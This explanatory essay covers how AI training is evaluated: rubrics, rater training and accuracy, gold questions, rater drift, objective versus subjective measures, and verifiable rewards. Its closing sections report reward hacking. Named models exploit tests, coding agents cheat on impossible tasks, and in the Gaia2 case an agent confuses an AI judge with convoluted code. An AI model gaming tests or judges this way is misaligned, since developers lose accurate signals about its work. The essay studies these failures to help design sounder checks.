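*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes giving points for a group of related criteria only if the answer meets all of them. In the chest pain example, the ambulance, warning signs and rest could form one group worth 9 points, and diet, exercise and smoking could form another worth 6. The answer without the ambulance would then earn 6 points and lose to the one that earns 9. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care.

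With this method, the medical model scored 36.8 instead of 26.0 on the physicians' general criteria, with no loss on the criteria for particular conversations. That was still far below the untrained model's 54.1, but shortening the answers by 42% had, on its own, recovered almost none of the lost score. Points from different groups still add up, so a model can make up for failing an important group by passing several easy ones.

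Other repairs change the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes correcting faults in a rubric before training begins, and *MetaRubric* (2026) describes revising it during training in response to the model's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to tailor its answers to a fixed list. Leaving out criteria can't supply one that nobody wrote, however, so a rubric that never penalises false claims still won't penalise them.

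*Rubric Dropout* measures gaming by having a stronger judge grade answers on the same criteria as the training judge. This catches answers that fool the weaker judge, but not answers that exploit flaws in the rubric both judges use. To find those, developers also need people or strong AI judges to compare whole answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric.

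## Training raters and testing their accuracy

A good rubric still depends on raters interpreting it the same way. Employers have tried to achieve this through training, and psychologists have mainly tested two kinds. One warns raters about common errors, and the other teaches them a shared standard for good and poor work.

### Warning raters about errors

Rater error training began as a short talk. According to *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990), Bittner defined halo and leniency for trainees in 1948 and told them to avoid both. By 1975 other psychologists had developed a workshop with videotapes, practice and feedback, and some of its effects lasted six months. Ratings showed less halo and leniency after the training.

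But a rater can reduce halo without judging any better. Suppose a chatbot response deserves a 4 on each of accuracy, clarity and tone, and a rater gives it those scores. After a lecture on halo, the rater worries that three equal scores look careless and enters 5, 4 and 3 instead. The scores are now more spread out, but two of them are wrong. A warning about leniency can likewise push raters to mark down a batch of good responses. Bernardin and Buckley argued in 1981 that trainees were learning a new response set, a habit of giving low scores on average and giving different criteria different scores.

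Before 1981, only three published studies of error training had measured accuracy. None found an improvement, and in Bernardin and Pence's study accuracy sometimes fell. In another, Borman's *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), training reduced halo but left accuracy unchanged. For *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (1983), Elaine Pulakos randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced only halo, and people who had both kinds of training rated less accurately than people who had accuracy training alone.

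These results fit *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, which reports an average correlation of only .05 between the usual error measures and accuracy, across ten studies with 1,096 people.

### Teaching a shared standard

Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training as the alternative. Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond rating accuracy*, describe a typical session of about 45 minutes:

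1. The trainer reads out the definition of each dimension and the points on its scale.
2. The trainer describes behaviour that illustrates different levels of performance.
3. Trainees watch a practice video of someone who does well on some dimensions and badly on others, and rate that person.
4. The group writes its ratings on a whiteboard and discusses them.
5. The trainer gives the experts' score for each dimension and explains it.

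In the fifth step, the trainer corrects trainees' specific mistakes. If a trainee gives a chatbot's answer a 4 for accuracy and the experts gave it a 2, the trainer can point out an invented reference that the trainee missed. A general warning about leniency would not have revealed that error.

Practice seems to matter a good deal. *Rater training*, which separated the parts of the method, found that repeated practice ratings made people more accurate. It also criticises earlier studies for weak control groups, which made it easy for training to look effective.

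Training also has to suit the rating form. In *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, Pulakos (1984) had 144 students rate videotaped managers. Half used behaviourally anchored scales, and half used forms that asked how often a manager did particular things. Frame-of-reference training worked best for the anchored scales. For the frequency forms, the only training that helped was practice in memorising and counting the listed behaviours. So a developer who trains people to score responses from 1 to 5 can't assume that the training will also improve their answers to a yes-or-no checklist.

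### Four kinds of inaccuracy

Researchers measure accuracy by comparing raters' scores with correct ones, which they usually take from experts. For the frequency forms, Pulakos gave ten experts the videotapes' scripts to study, and accepted an answer when at least eight of them agreed on it. All ten agreed on 76% of the items. Gorman and colleagues relied on three experienced graduate students, who rated each video separately and then met to settle on final scores. Critics object that researchers set such scores in different ways and that the experts often disagree. Expert scores also can't reveal a mistake that all the experts make.

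A rater can miss the experts' scores in several ways. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, worked out a way to separate them while studying how well people predict each other's answers to questionnaires. Appraisal researchers apply his algebra to ratings:

average squared error = E² + DE² + SA² + DA²

- **Elevation (E)** is the error in overall level, the gap between the rater's average score and the experts'.
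- **Differential elevation (DE)** is the error in how far each person or response stands above or below the average.
- **Stereotype accuracy (SA)** is the error in how far each dimension stands above or below the average, across everyone rated.
- **Differential accuracy (DA)** is the error in the interaction, meaning the particular strengths and weaknesses of each person or response.

A lower figure is better for all four measures, including the two with "accuracy" in their names. In the example below, four raters each score two chatbot responses, A and B. Every score is off by one point, so each rater has an average squared error of 1.

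| Rater | A: accuracy, clarity | B: accuracy, clarity | Source of the error | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5, 4 | 3, 4 | | A |
| Dana | 4, 3 | 2, 3 | Overall level | A |
| Eli | 4, 3 | 4, 5 | Differences between responses | B |
| Gita | 4, 5 | 2, 5 | Differences between criteria | A |
| Hugo | 4, 5 | 4, 3 | Interaction | A |

Dana is too strict but ranks the responses correctly. Eli's average is exactly right, yet he prefers the worse response. If the developer wants to know which response is better overall, Eli's error is the one that makes the data wrong. Hugo also chooses A, but he rates the two responses as equally accurate, while the experts score them two points apart. This error matters when a developer collects a separate preference for each criterion. A developer who ranked these raters by average error would treat all four as equally good.

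Even the error in differences between responses combines two things, the order of the scores and how widely the rater spreads them. Cronbach separated these as well:

DE² = s² + t² − 2 × r × s × t

Here s is the standard deviation of the rater's average scores for the responses, t is that of the experts' averages, and r is the correlation between the two. Suppose t is 1 and r is a mediocre 0.4. If the rater spreads scores as widely as the experts do, DE² is 1.2. If the rater's spread is only 0.4, DE² falls to 0.84. Someone who gives every response the same score gets 1.0, better than the first rater's 1.2, although such scores are useless for choosing between responses. Developers who test people for preference work should therefore check whether those people choose the right response, and pay little attention to how close their scores are to the experts'.

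### How much training improves accuracy

Two meta-analyses have combined the experiments on frame-of-reference training. Woehr and Huffcutt's *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994) estimated its effect on accuracy at .83 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited*, by Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), included more than four times as many studies and estimated the effect at .50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater was more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate and about 69% by the second. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019) suggest in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* that the number of studies and the choice of accuracy measure may explain the difference.

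Training improves some kinds of accuracy more than others, so its measured effect depends on which kind a study measures. Roch and colleagues found one of the largest gains on a measure by Borman, which correlates a rater's scores with experts' scores across the people rated. Stamoulis found that training improved all of Cronbach's components of accuracy except overall level. Both results are encouraging for preference data, where order matters more than level.

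Gorman and colleagues pooled four earlier studies to see where frame-of-reference training helps. Of 471 students, 302 had the training, and the rest watched a general video about appraisal. Everyone then rated two executives on video, one good and one poor. Training made almost no difference to the average ratings of the good executive. For the poor one, the two groups' averages clearly differed on five of six ratings, and in most cases the untrained students were more generous. The researchers conclude that the training is most effective at helping people identify poor performance, and suggest practicing with more examples of it.

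Their figures suggest a slightly different reading, because the untrained students were not too lenient as a group. Averaged over the five separate dimensions, the experts and the untrained students both gave the poor executive 2.86, while the trained students gave 2.76. The untrained students disagreed with each other more than the trained students did, and on average they were too generous on three dimensions and too harsh on the other two. The difference between the two executives accounted for 54.6% of the variance in the trained students' ratings and 33.5% in the untrained students' ratings. The trained students distinguished the executives more sharply, and their ratings also contained less noise. The study used only two videos, so the executives' age or looks could have affected the result, and the control group had no practice video.

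### The missing evidence from workplaces

In the 2015 debate on abolishing ratings, which Pulakos introduced in *Background to the Debate*, Murphy's side accepted that both kinds of training work in a limited sense. Raters told not to rate too high become a bit more likely to comply, and raters given a clearer standard agree a bit more. But they argued that neither kind has markedly improved ratings in organisations.

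Murphy's side also pointed out that measuring accuracy outside a controlled experiment is prohibitively difficult, since nobody has expert scores for a year of an employee's work. Gorman, in *Creating HR success*, acknowledges that researchers know little about how employers use the training. The lack of proven gains is therefore weak evidence that training fails, but it also gives employers no reason to expect the full laboratory effect.

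Trials with working professionals have had mixed results. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them assess trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect on the assessment tools. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues compared several training programmes among 85 students and 42 employees. In both samples, the programme that combined all the main kinds of training brought ratings of an office worker's core tasks closest to the experts' scores, but the groups were small.

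Surgeons may already share a standard for tying knots, which would leave little for training to add. Bernardin and Buckley expected training to help raters with unusual standards the most. Stamoulis tested this and did not find that those raters' accuracy improved more than others'.

AI rating resembles these experiments more than office appraisal does, because raters judge a response they have just read and a developer can ask experts to rate the same response. The laboratory results may therefore apply better to AI raters than to supervisors, but this still needs testing.

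### How AI raters qualify and train

Some published procedures for AI raters look much like frame-of-reference training. The raters for *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, read definitions of 11 categories of risk and 48 narrower risks. For each category, they studied a safe, an unsafe and a borderline example with explanations. They then labelled 15 or 30 practice items alone and discussed their disagreements, a step often called calibration or norming. They had to match at least 80% of the expert labels on the practice items before starting the main work.

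Many people can pass a test that short by luck. On 15 items, someone who would be right 70% of the time in the long run has a 30% chance of reaching 80%. Someone who would be right 85% of the time has an 18% chance of failing. With 30 items, the weaker rater's chance of passing falls to about 16%.

Other projects keep training raters during the work. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) describes a pilot with 50 to 100 items, after which the researchers told raters about common mistakes and rewrote the instructions. They also decided hard cases themselves, which is called adjudication, and added recurring ones to the guidelines. Adjudication gives all raters the same answer to a recurring problem, so they will agree on it even if the ruling was poor.

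In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), raters of AI feedback on stories took a tutorial and then a quiz on three stories that experts had labelled. After each batch, the researchers checked raters' agreement and working time, and graded the work of anyone who stood out. They had other people redo about 360 responses.

Screening doesn't always change the outcome much. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a separate team recruited graduates at $35 an hour to judge documents in their own subjects. The team could exclude people for failed attention checks or low agreement, but excluded only one. Adding that person's 14 reviews back to the other 933 changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%.

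Accounts like these describe procedures but don't test them. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to training or no training, had them compare ordinary chatbot responses, and then checked both groups' judgments against those of experts. The benefit of frame-of-reference training for preference data is therefore still an inference from studies in which raters judged videotaped employees.

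In the nearest experiment, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared pairs of short drives by a simulated car, which lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and earned 50 for reaching its goal. One drive might earn more points while the other showed better decisions given where the car started. Some learning algorithms are built on the assumption that people prefer the drive with more points, and others that they prefer the one with better decisions. Training people to judge by points or by decisions made their choices follow that rule closely. But when they had to apply their training to a new task, people trained on one of the two rules did not follow it at all. The researchers suspect that applying the rule to a new task was too demanding.

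That experiment shows that training can change how people choose, but this doesn't necessarily make them better judges. In the car game, the researchers knew the value of every move. A chatbot's response has no such score, so training can only bring raters closer to the standard of the experts who wrote the practice answers. If those experts favour long answers, trained raters will learn to favour them too, and more consistently than before. A shared standard makes sense for factual accuracy, but for humour or warmth it may erase differences that the developer wanted to learn about.

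### What gold questions miss

Once the work begins, developers can keep testing raters with gold questions hidden among the ordinary items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a person provides. Someone who makes 400 comparisons would get 20 gold questions. If they answer 16 correctly, their estimated accuracy is 80%, with a margin of error of about 18 points. Twenty questions are therefore enough to detect random clicking but too few to distinguish a good rater from a fair one.

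The choice of questions also limits what the test can measure. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends pairs of responses where the preferred one is highly certain. This avoids penalizing raters for a reasonable opinion, but such pairs tend to be easy. A rater may judge every pair correctly and still miss the subtle errors that experts are hired to catch.

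Experts themselves disagree on some harder questions. Suppose they split evenly on 30% of the gold questions, and the developer records one expert's choice as correct. A rater as good as the experts will match all the clear answers and, on average, half of the contested ones, for a score of 85%. A pass mark of 90% would exclude most such raters. Developers could leave contested questions out of the score and use them in calibration sessions, where raters can explain their choices.

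Raters may also learn to recognise gold questions. When the pool is small, the same questions recur and workers flag them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* also cites research on workers who collude to defeat the test. A rater who knows which items are gold questions can answer those carefully and skim the rest, so a perfect record on the gold questions may be weak evidence of accuracy on the other 380 comparisons. Developers can create new gold questions by altering items that people have already labelled, such as by inserting a false date into a good answer, and checking the results manually. This tests whether raters catch errors of that kind, although a planted mistake may be easier to notice than a model's own.

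### Drift and retraining

Raters who pass a qualifying test may judge differently months later, or even by the end of the same afternoon. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who each labelled 200 images, with ten attention checks mixed in. Their average accuracy was 94.9%. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 images, then got much worse and passed only six of the checks. Another passed eight, although their accuracy also fell in the second half before partly recovering. These cases show that a rater can pass most attention checks while becoming less accurate, but they don't show how common such changes are, because the researchers selected these people for their changing accuracy.

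Hidden repeats, which can expose inconsistent raters, can also help detect drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether a rhetorical habit in research papers was annoying, and each saw 80 items twice. The first person gave the same label both times on 61 items, and the second on 67. The second person called 5.6% of recent items annoying in the first batch but 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so checking only for gradual change within a session would have missed the jump.

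Standards can also shift across a whole population of raters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They used only models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. People had become harder to please, but their ranking of the models held steady. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

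The same voters became harsher over time, although the researchers identified voters by network address, which several people can share. Voters who arrived in 2024 were also harsher, from their first recorded vote, than those who had arrived in 2023, so a developer can't restore the old standard by hiring new raters. The site's log doesn't contain the prompts, so harder questions could explain part of the rise in harshness, but the rise persisted when the researchers controlled for language, topic and several measures of difficulty.

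Drift can also make raters more lenient. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves. Between the waves, the researchers tuned an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to select new ideas. The new AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but a human-written idea that appeared unchanged in both waves gained 0.44 points, so the apparent improvement was smaller than the drift.

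Developers can correct this drift by keeping a fixed set of responses and having people rate it again each month. If scores rise by 0.4 for the fixed set and by 0.3 for a new model, the model has not improved. Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction, estimating each month's change in voters' harshness from votes on other models. The correction reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

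A shift in level alone does little harm to pairwise choices, so it hardly justifies retraining. But adjusting for level can't correct a rater who starts choosing the worse response on gold questions or reversing earlier choices on hidden repeats. The obvious response is another practice session with feedback, though evidence is lacking on how often AI raters need one. Retraining can also change the standard raters apply, particularly if the guidelines have changed since the first session. Raters should judge the fixed set just before and just after retraining so that the developer doesn't mistake a new standard for a change in the model.

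## Human judgement and objective measures

Rater training uses experts' scores as the standard, but those scores are still opinions. Employers have often hoped to avoid opinions by counting results, such as sales, units produced or customer complaints. AI developers do much the same when they reward a model for passing tests.

### How far ratings and counts agree

In 1995 Bommer and colleagues combined studies that had both supervisors' ratings and objective measures for the same employees. They estimated a correlation of .389 between the two after statistical corrections, so the two share about 15% of their variance. Heneman had earlier estimated the correlation at .27, according to the National Research Council, after finding only 23 usable studies, with 3,178 workers, in more than 50 years of research. The plausible range ran from −.07 to .61, so ratings and objective measures may be unrelated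 in some workplaces. The council adds that it was unclear from the review whether the two concerned the same part of the job.

These figures show that an employer can't substitute one measure for the other, but they don't show which is better. Suppose that a call-centre agent's performance is the sum of speed and care, which vary equally and are uncorrelated. If the call log measures speed perfectly and the supervisor judges care perfectly, the log and the rating have a correlation of zero, yet each correlates .71 with performance, and together they measure it exactly. An employer who dropped the ratings because of the zero correlation would no longer measure care, which accounts for half of the variance in performance.

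Even a high correlation between ratings and objective measures wouldn't show that either one measures performance well. A salesperson with a rich territory will sell more and probably also impress the boss, so both the sales figures and the boss's rating may reflect the same good luck.

### Deficiency and contamination

Psychologists call it criterion deficiency when a measure leaves out something that matters, as the call log leaves out care. They call it criterion contamination when a measure includes something that doesn't matter, as the sales figures include the effect of territory.

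The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) gives the example of military training grades, which depend largely on written tests. They may therefore favour recruits with good verbal skills (contamination) and leave out the handling of equipment (deficiency). The wartime bombardier test is another example of deficiency, since success in training did not include hitting a target over enemy territory.

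Even tests of people doing the actual job can give inconsistent scores and depend on human judgement. When the US Marine Corps tested infantry riflemen twice on practical tasks, the two sets of scores correlated at .73 for land navigation, .45 for firing a rifle, .25 for hand grenades and .20 for one of the automatic weapon tasks. The designers also had to choose how much each task counted, and they gave land navigation three times the weight of grenades. A general aptitude score correlated .51 with land navigation and .13 with live rifle fire, so how well aptitude seems to predict a rifleman's overall performance depends partly on these weights.

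The National Research Council calls the division into objective and subjective measures "a false distinction". Somebody always has to judge which parts of a job matter and what counts as doing them well. Using a measure day to day takes less judgement than choosing it. Once a firm has decided to count calls, for example, a supervisor can't inflate the count for an agent they like.

Objective measures can also be less stable than ratings. *The impact of job complexity and performance measurement on the temporal consistency* (2005), a meta-analysis, estimated test-retest reliabilities that ranged from .83 for subjective measures in simple jobs to .50 for objective measures in complex ones. These two figures differ in job complexity as well as type of measure, so the type of measure doesn't explain the whole gap. A more stable measure also isn't necessarily more accurate. A supervisor who remembers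 last year's rating may repeat it, while a good salesperson's figures can collapse because one customer went bankrupt.

*The Use of Objective Measures as Criteria in I/O Psychology* (2012) describes any single objective measure, or small set of them, as inherently deficient and contaminated, and finds that using ratings as well is appropriate in most cases.

### Paying for what can be counted

A deficient measure does more damage once an employer pays people by it. Economists show this with a model of a two-part job. The worker puts effort e1 into the first part and e2 into the second, and the employer gains e1 + e2. The measure covers only e1. The burden of effort on the worker is (e1² + e2²) / 2, so each extra unit is harder than the last. The surplus is the employer's gain minus the worker's burden.

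If the employer pays one unit of money for each measured unit, the worker maximizes e1 − e1²/2 by choosing e1 = 1. Effort on the second part earns nothing, so e2 is 0.

| What the employer rewards | e1 | e2 | Gain | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The measured part only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The measured part, and the other at half the rate | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 5/8 | 7/8 |
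| Both parts in full | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A bigger bonus for the measured part doesn't help. If the bonus rate doubles, the worker raises e1 to 2. The gain and the cost are then both 2, so the surplus is zero.

In this version the bonus never reduces e2, which would be zero even without it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied the case in which the two parts of the job compete for the worker's attention. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary willingly works eight hours a day and, as the school asks, spends four on tested skills and four on writing and curiosity. If the value of each kind of teaching equals the square root of the hours spent on it, the day is worth √4 + √4 = 4. If a bonus for test scores then leads the teacher to work nine hours, all on tested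 skills, the value of the day falls to √9 = 3 even though the scores go up.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when a good measure of output exists. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any task that competes with it for the worker's attention. They also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks for a strong bonus and another does the rest for a fixed wage. They mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a statewide test in 1989. The scores rose without any improvement even in the tested skills, which is a different fault from neglecting untested qualities such as curiosity.

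### How judgement can correct a measure

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, collect cases where employees improved the measure they were paid on in ways their firms did not intend. Division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services they had not yet received. Sears paid car mechanics according to the profit on repairs, and mechanics talked customers into repairs they didn't need.

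Their model shows how far an employer should trust a distorted measure. Let μ be the amount by which a day's effort shows up in the measure, relative to its real value. On a day when μ is 2, effort counts double, and on a day when μ is 0 it doesn't count at all. The worker knows which kind of day it is and the employer doesn't. If μ averages 1, the best bonus rate is

best rate = 1 / (1 + variance of μ)

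where 1 would be the right rate for a perfect measure. With a variance of 1, the employer should pay half that rate, and will get half the surplus that a perfect measure would allow. Paying the full rate would leave no surplus at all, because people would work hardest on the days when it looks best.

A supervisor's judgement can make up for some of what objective measures miss. In the table above, rewarding the unmeasured part at half the proper rate recovers three quarters of the lost surplus. Baker and colleagues give the example of Lincoln Electric, a welding equipment maker famous for paying by the piece. In a typical year, half of a worker's pay there came from a bonus that depended on management's view of the worker's cooperation, innovation and dependability.

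A bonus based on a supervisor's opinion depends on trust, because no court can check the opinion. The firm can always say that the work was poor and keep the money, so workers will believe in the bonus only if a bad reputation would hurt the firm more than keeping the money would help it. A nearly perfect objective measure can therefore make the subjective bonus impossible, since a firm that broke its word could use the measure instead. Training an AI model doesn't raise this question of trust, but developers do have to worry about whether the raters' judgement is good, just as firms have to worry that supervisors' motives and errors can distort a bonus.

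### An experiment in a bank

Objective measures can still work better than unaided judgement when they cover most of what the employer wants. Manthei and Sliwka (2018), in *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, analysed an experiment that a German retail bank ran in 2003. Its branch managers had to rely on their own impressions to divide a bonus among their staff. In 23 of more than 250 branches, the bank began to show managers the profit each employee brought in from each product, and told them to use these figures for targets and bonuses.

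Total profit in those branches rose by about 2% compared with the others. In the largest fifth of branches it rose by more than 5%, presumably because a manager with many staff sees less of each one. Profit from investment products rose by about 18%, while profit from loans hardly changed. Loans had brought in more than 90% of profits, so managers had probably already been watching them closely.

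The smallest branches, with up to six full-time staff, gained nothing overall. Their profit from investment products rose by almost 28%, but profit from loans fell by nearly 3%. The same people sold everything there, so time spent explaining investment funds left less time for selling loans. Larger branches could let people specialise, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend.

Part of the gain may also have come from sales that staff delayed. They made about 10% more appointments with customers as soon as they heard about the change, two months before it began, but profits rose only once the bank was measuring them. Manthei and Sliwka infer that staff held sales back until the sales counted.

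The bank was a favourable case for an objective measure, because profit by product covers most of what a bank wants from its sales staff. Managers still divided the bonus. Results can be worse when a count leaves out more of what matters in the job. Manthei and Sliwka cite a study by Hong and colleagues in which piece rates in Chinese factories raised quantity but significantly reduced quality.

### Where verifiable rewards work

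In AI training, the equivalent of the piece rate is the verifiable reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), this method has driven the recent progress of reasoning models, mainly in mathematics and programming. The checker marks a wrong sum as wrong however confidently it is stated, so it avoids the biases of raters who prefer long or assertive answers.

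Automatic checkers make mistakes even in mathematics. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several on 750 answers to problems whose solutions are hard to check automatically, for example because the same answer can take several forms. They also tested a reward model trained for mathematics, counting an answer as accepted if its reward passed a threshold.

| Method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
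|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule-based checker | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Best rule-based checker | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Reward model, low threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, high threshold | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected many right ones. The reward model accepted many wrong answers at the low threshold, and at the high threshold it made both errors more often than the best checker.

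Accepting wrong answers is usually more dangerous than rejecting right ones, because a model can learn to produce more wrong answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tested this on a task with rules written as executable code, so the researchers knew the true reward for every response. In every replication, training with an over-generous checker led to lower true reward than training on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most replications. The study used small models, with four billion parameters, and only one training method.

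Rejecting right answers can also teach a model to say "I don't know" when it should answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" 0. A model that is right 70% of the time should answer, since its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the checker recognises only half of its right answers, its expected score falls to 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.3, and it does better to say "I don't know". *TruthRL* (2025) reports a similar result. With a simple rule-based checker, the trained model declined to answer the vast majority of questions, while using a language model as the checker gave much better results.

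### What tests miss and what people miss

Software tests check a model's work less completely than the answer to a sum does. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how far tests fall short on SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, models fix real problems in open-source software and must pass the project's tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who had written them.

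Maintainers judged roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests not good enough to accept. The models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when measured automatically. They objected to poor code quality, to changes that broke other code, and sometimes to fixes that didn't solve the problem. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so today's gap may well be different.

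The maintainers were an imperfect standard too. When METR slipped in human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The figures above adjust for this by treating 68% as 100%. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

Tests can also be too demanding. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and that such tests may fail a different solution that works. This contaminates the score, which then depends partly on whether a model solved the problem the same way as the original programmer. Such contamination was rare in a small check by METR, where maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a valid fix for only one problem.

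Maintainers miss things that measurement would reveal. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had accepted, 18 produced the intended improvement, and nine produced no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the old, slow code also passed the tests that came with the fix, so those tests couldn't show an improvement. People are good at seeing that code is clumsy, but they have to time it to find out whether it is faster.

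### How models exploit tests

The errors so far came from measuring work that nobody had tailored to the test. Training adds pressure to pass by any means, which can lead to reward hacking, as it does with rubrics. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) lists reports from 2025 of reward hacking in leading models of the time. METR found it in OpenAI's o3 and, in a preliminary evaluation, in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The research group Palisade found something similar when reasoning models played chess. According to work cited in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a model can get a nearly perfect score on some benchmarks by hacking alone.

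*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reduces the problem to a simple case. A language model has to replace a series of digits, but the verifier checks only the last pair, so a response with the right ending and mistakes everywhere else gets the same reward as a perfect one. This is equivalent to the two-part job with a measure that records only e1.

This does more harm on harder tasks. If training reaches its ideal end point, responses with the same reward stay in their original ratio, and unrewarded responses disappear. Suppose a model at first solves a programming task honestly 20% of the time and cheats the tests 1% of the time. After training, about 5% of its solutions will be cheats. If it solves a harder task honestly only 0.1% of the time and still cheats 1% of the time, about 91% will be cheats. On an impossible task, every rewarded solution is a cheat. Real training stops short of the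 ideal, but the pattern fits a finding by Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), that coding agents often exploit the tests on impossible tasks.

Developers can look for weaknesses in a checker before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes attacking the checker with altered responses to see which ones it wrongly accepts. Two typical weaknesses are running only the tests that the model can see and taking a program's printed output as proof that it works.

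Repairing the holes is harder, and an AI judge can't reliably tell whether a repair has worked. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a program generated new tests to block known exploits, and an AI judge predicted whether each test would work. The researchers then ran the tests. Running them could settle 61 of the cases where the judge had predicted success, and the judge was wrong in 30 of those. It classified seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one was. The judge's opinion was unnecessary because the tests were easy to run.

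### Mixing tests with judgement

If a checker's score is simply added to a reward model's score, a wrong answer can outscore a right one when the reward model rates it much higher. Tao and colleagues found that simple blending made training unstable. They instead used the checker to sort responses into right and wrong, and the reward model only to rank responses within each group. In the example below, the reward model can change a score by at most 0.1.

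| Response | Checker | Reward model's score | Simple sum | Combined by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right (1) | 3 | 4 | 1.1 |
| B | Right (1) | 1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| C | Wrong (0) | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| D | Wrong (0) | 2 | 2 | −0.1 |

Simply adding the scores ranks the wrong answer C first, but combining them by group prevents C from ranking above B. The reward model is still useful, especially when all the responses to a problem fail, because the checker alone would give each of them a 0 and the model being trained would learn nothing from the problem.

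On problems that are hard to check, a small model trained in this way scored 66.3, against 57.1 with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. The lead over the checker alone might have been a little smaller with a better checker, because that version appears to have used one that marked just 39% of right answers as correct in the earlier test. The reward model also specialised in mathematics, so the experiment combined two estimates of correctness and doesn't show what happens when a developer adds people's taste in style to a test of correctness.

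*VeriGate* (2026) supports the same design. In its comparison, a method that lets the checker decide when to use scores for the separate steps of a solution did better than one that always adds those scores to the checker's reward.

Another option is to mix different kinds of task in the same training. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) combined mathematics problems with ordinary chat requests and scored both with one reward model. The trained model kept its gains in mathematics and added most of the available gains in open-ended conversation. The small bank branches had to give up loans to sell investments, but here the two kinds of work did not noticeably compete, at least on the paper's benchmarks.

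Judgement can also fix a specific weakness in a checker. During training for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complicated code, which confused the AI judge in the checker so that it passed them. The researchers added a general check of style, and the exploit stopped. The case gives only limited support for schemes that mix judgement with objective measures, because the agent had exploited the judged part of the checker.

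After training, developers can start with the checks that take the least effort and leave human review for last. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a system in which an agent's fix must first pass the test that had failed. An AI judge then assesses the fix's quality, a wider set of automatic tests checks whether it broke anything else, and finally the team that owns the test reviews it. Human reviewers spend no time on fixes that plainly don't work, and can concentrate on the faults that tests miss.

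### When to rely on which

The choice between human judgement and an objective measure depends on how much of what matters the measure covers, and on how hard people or models will work to raise their score. A computer check of a proof is a nearly complete measure because it examines every step. Developers can reward passing it as strongly as they like, once someone has confirmed that the formal statement is the intended one.

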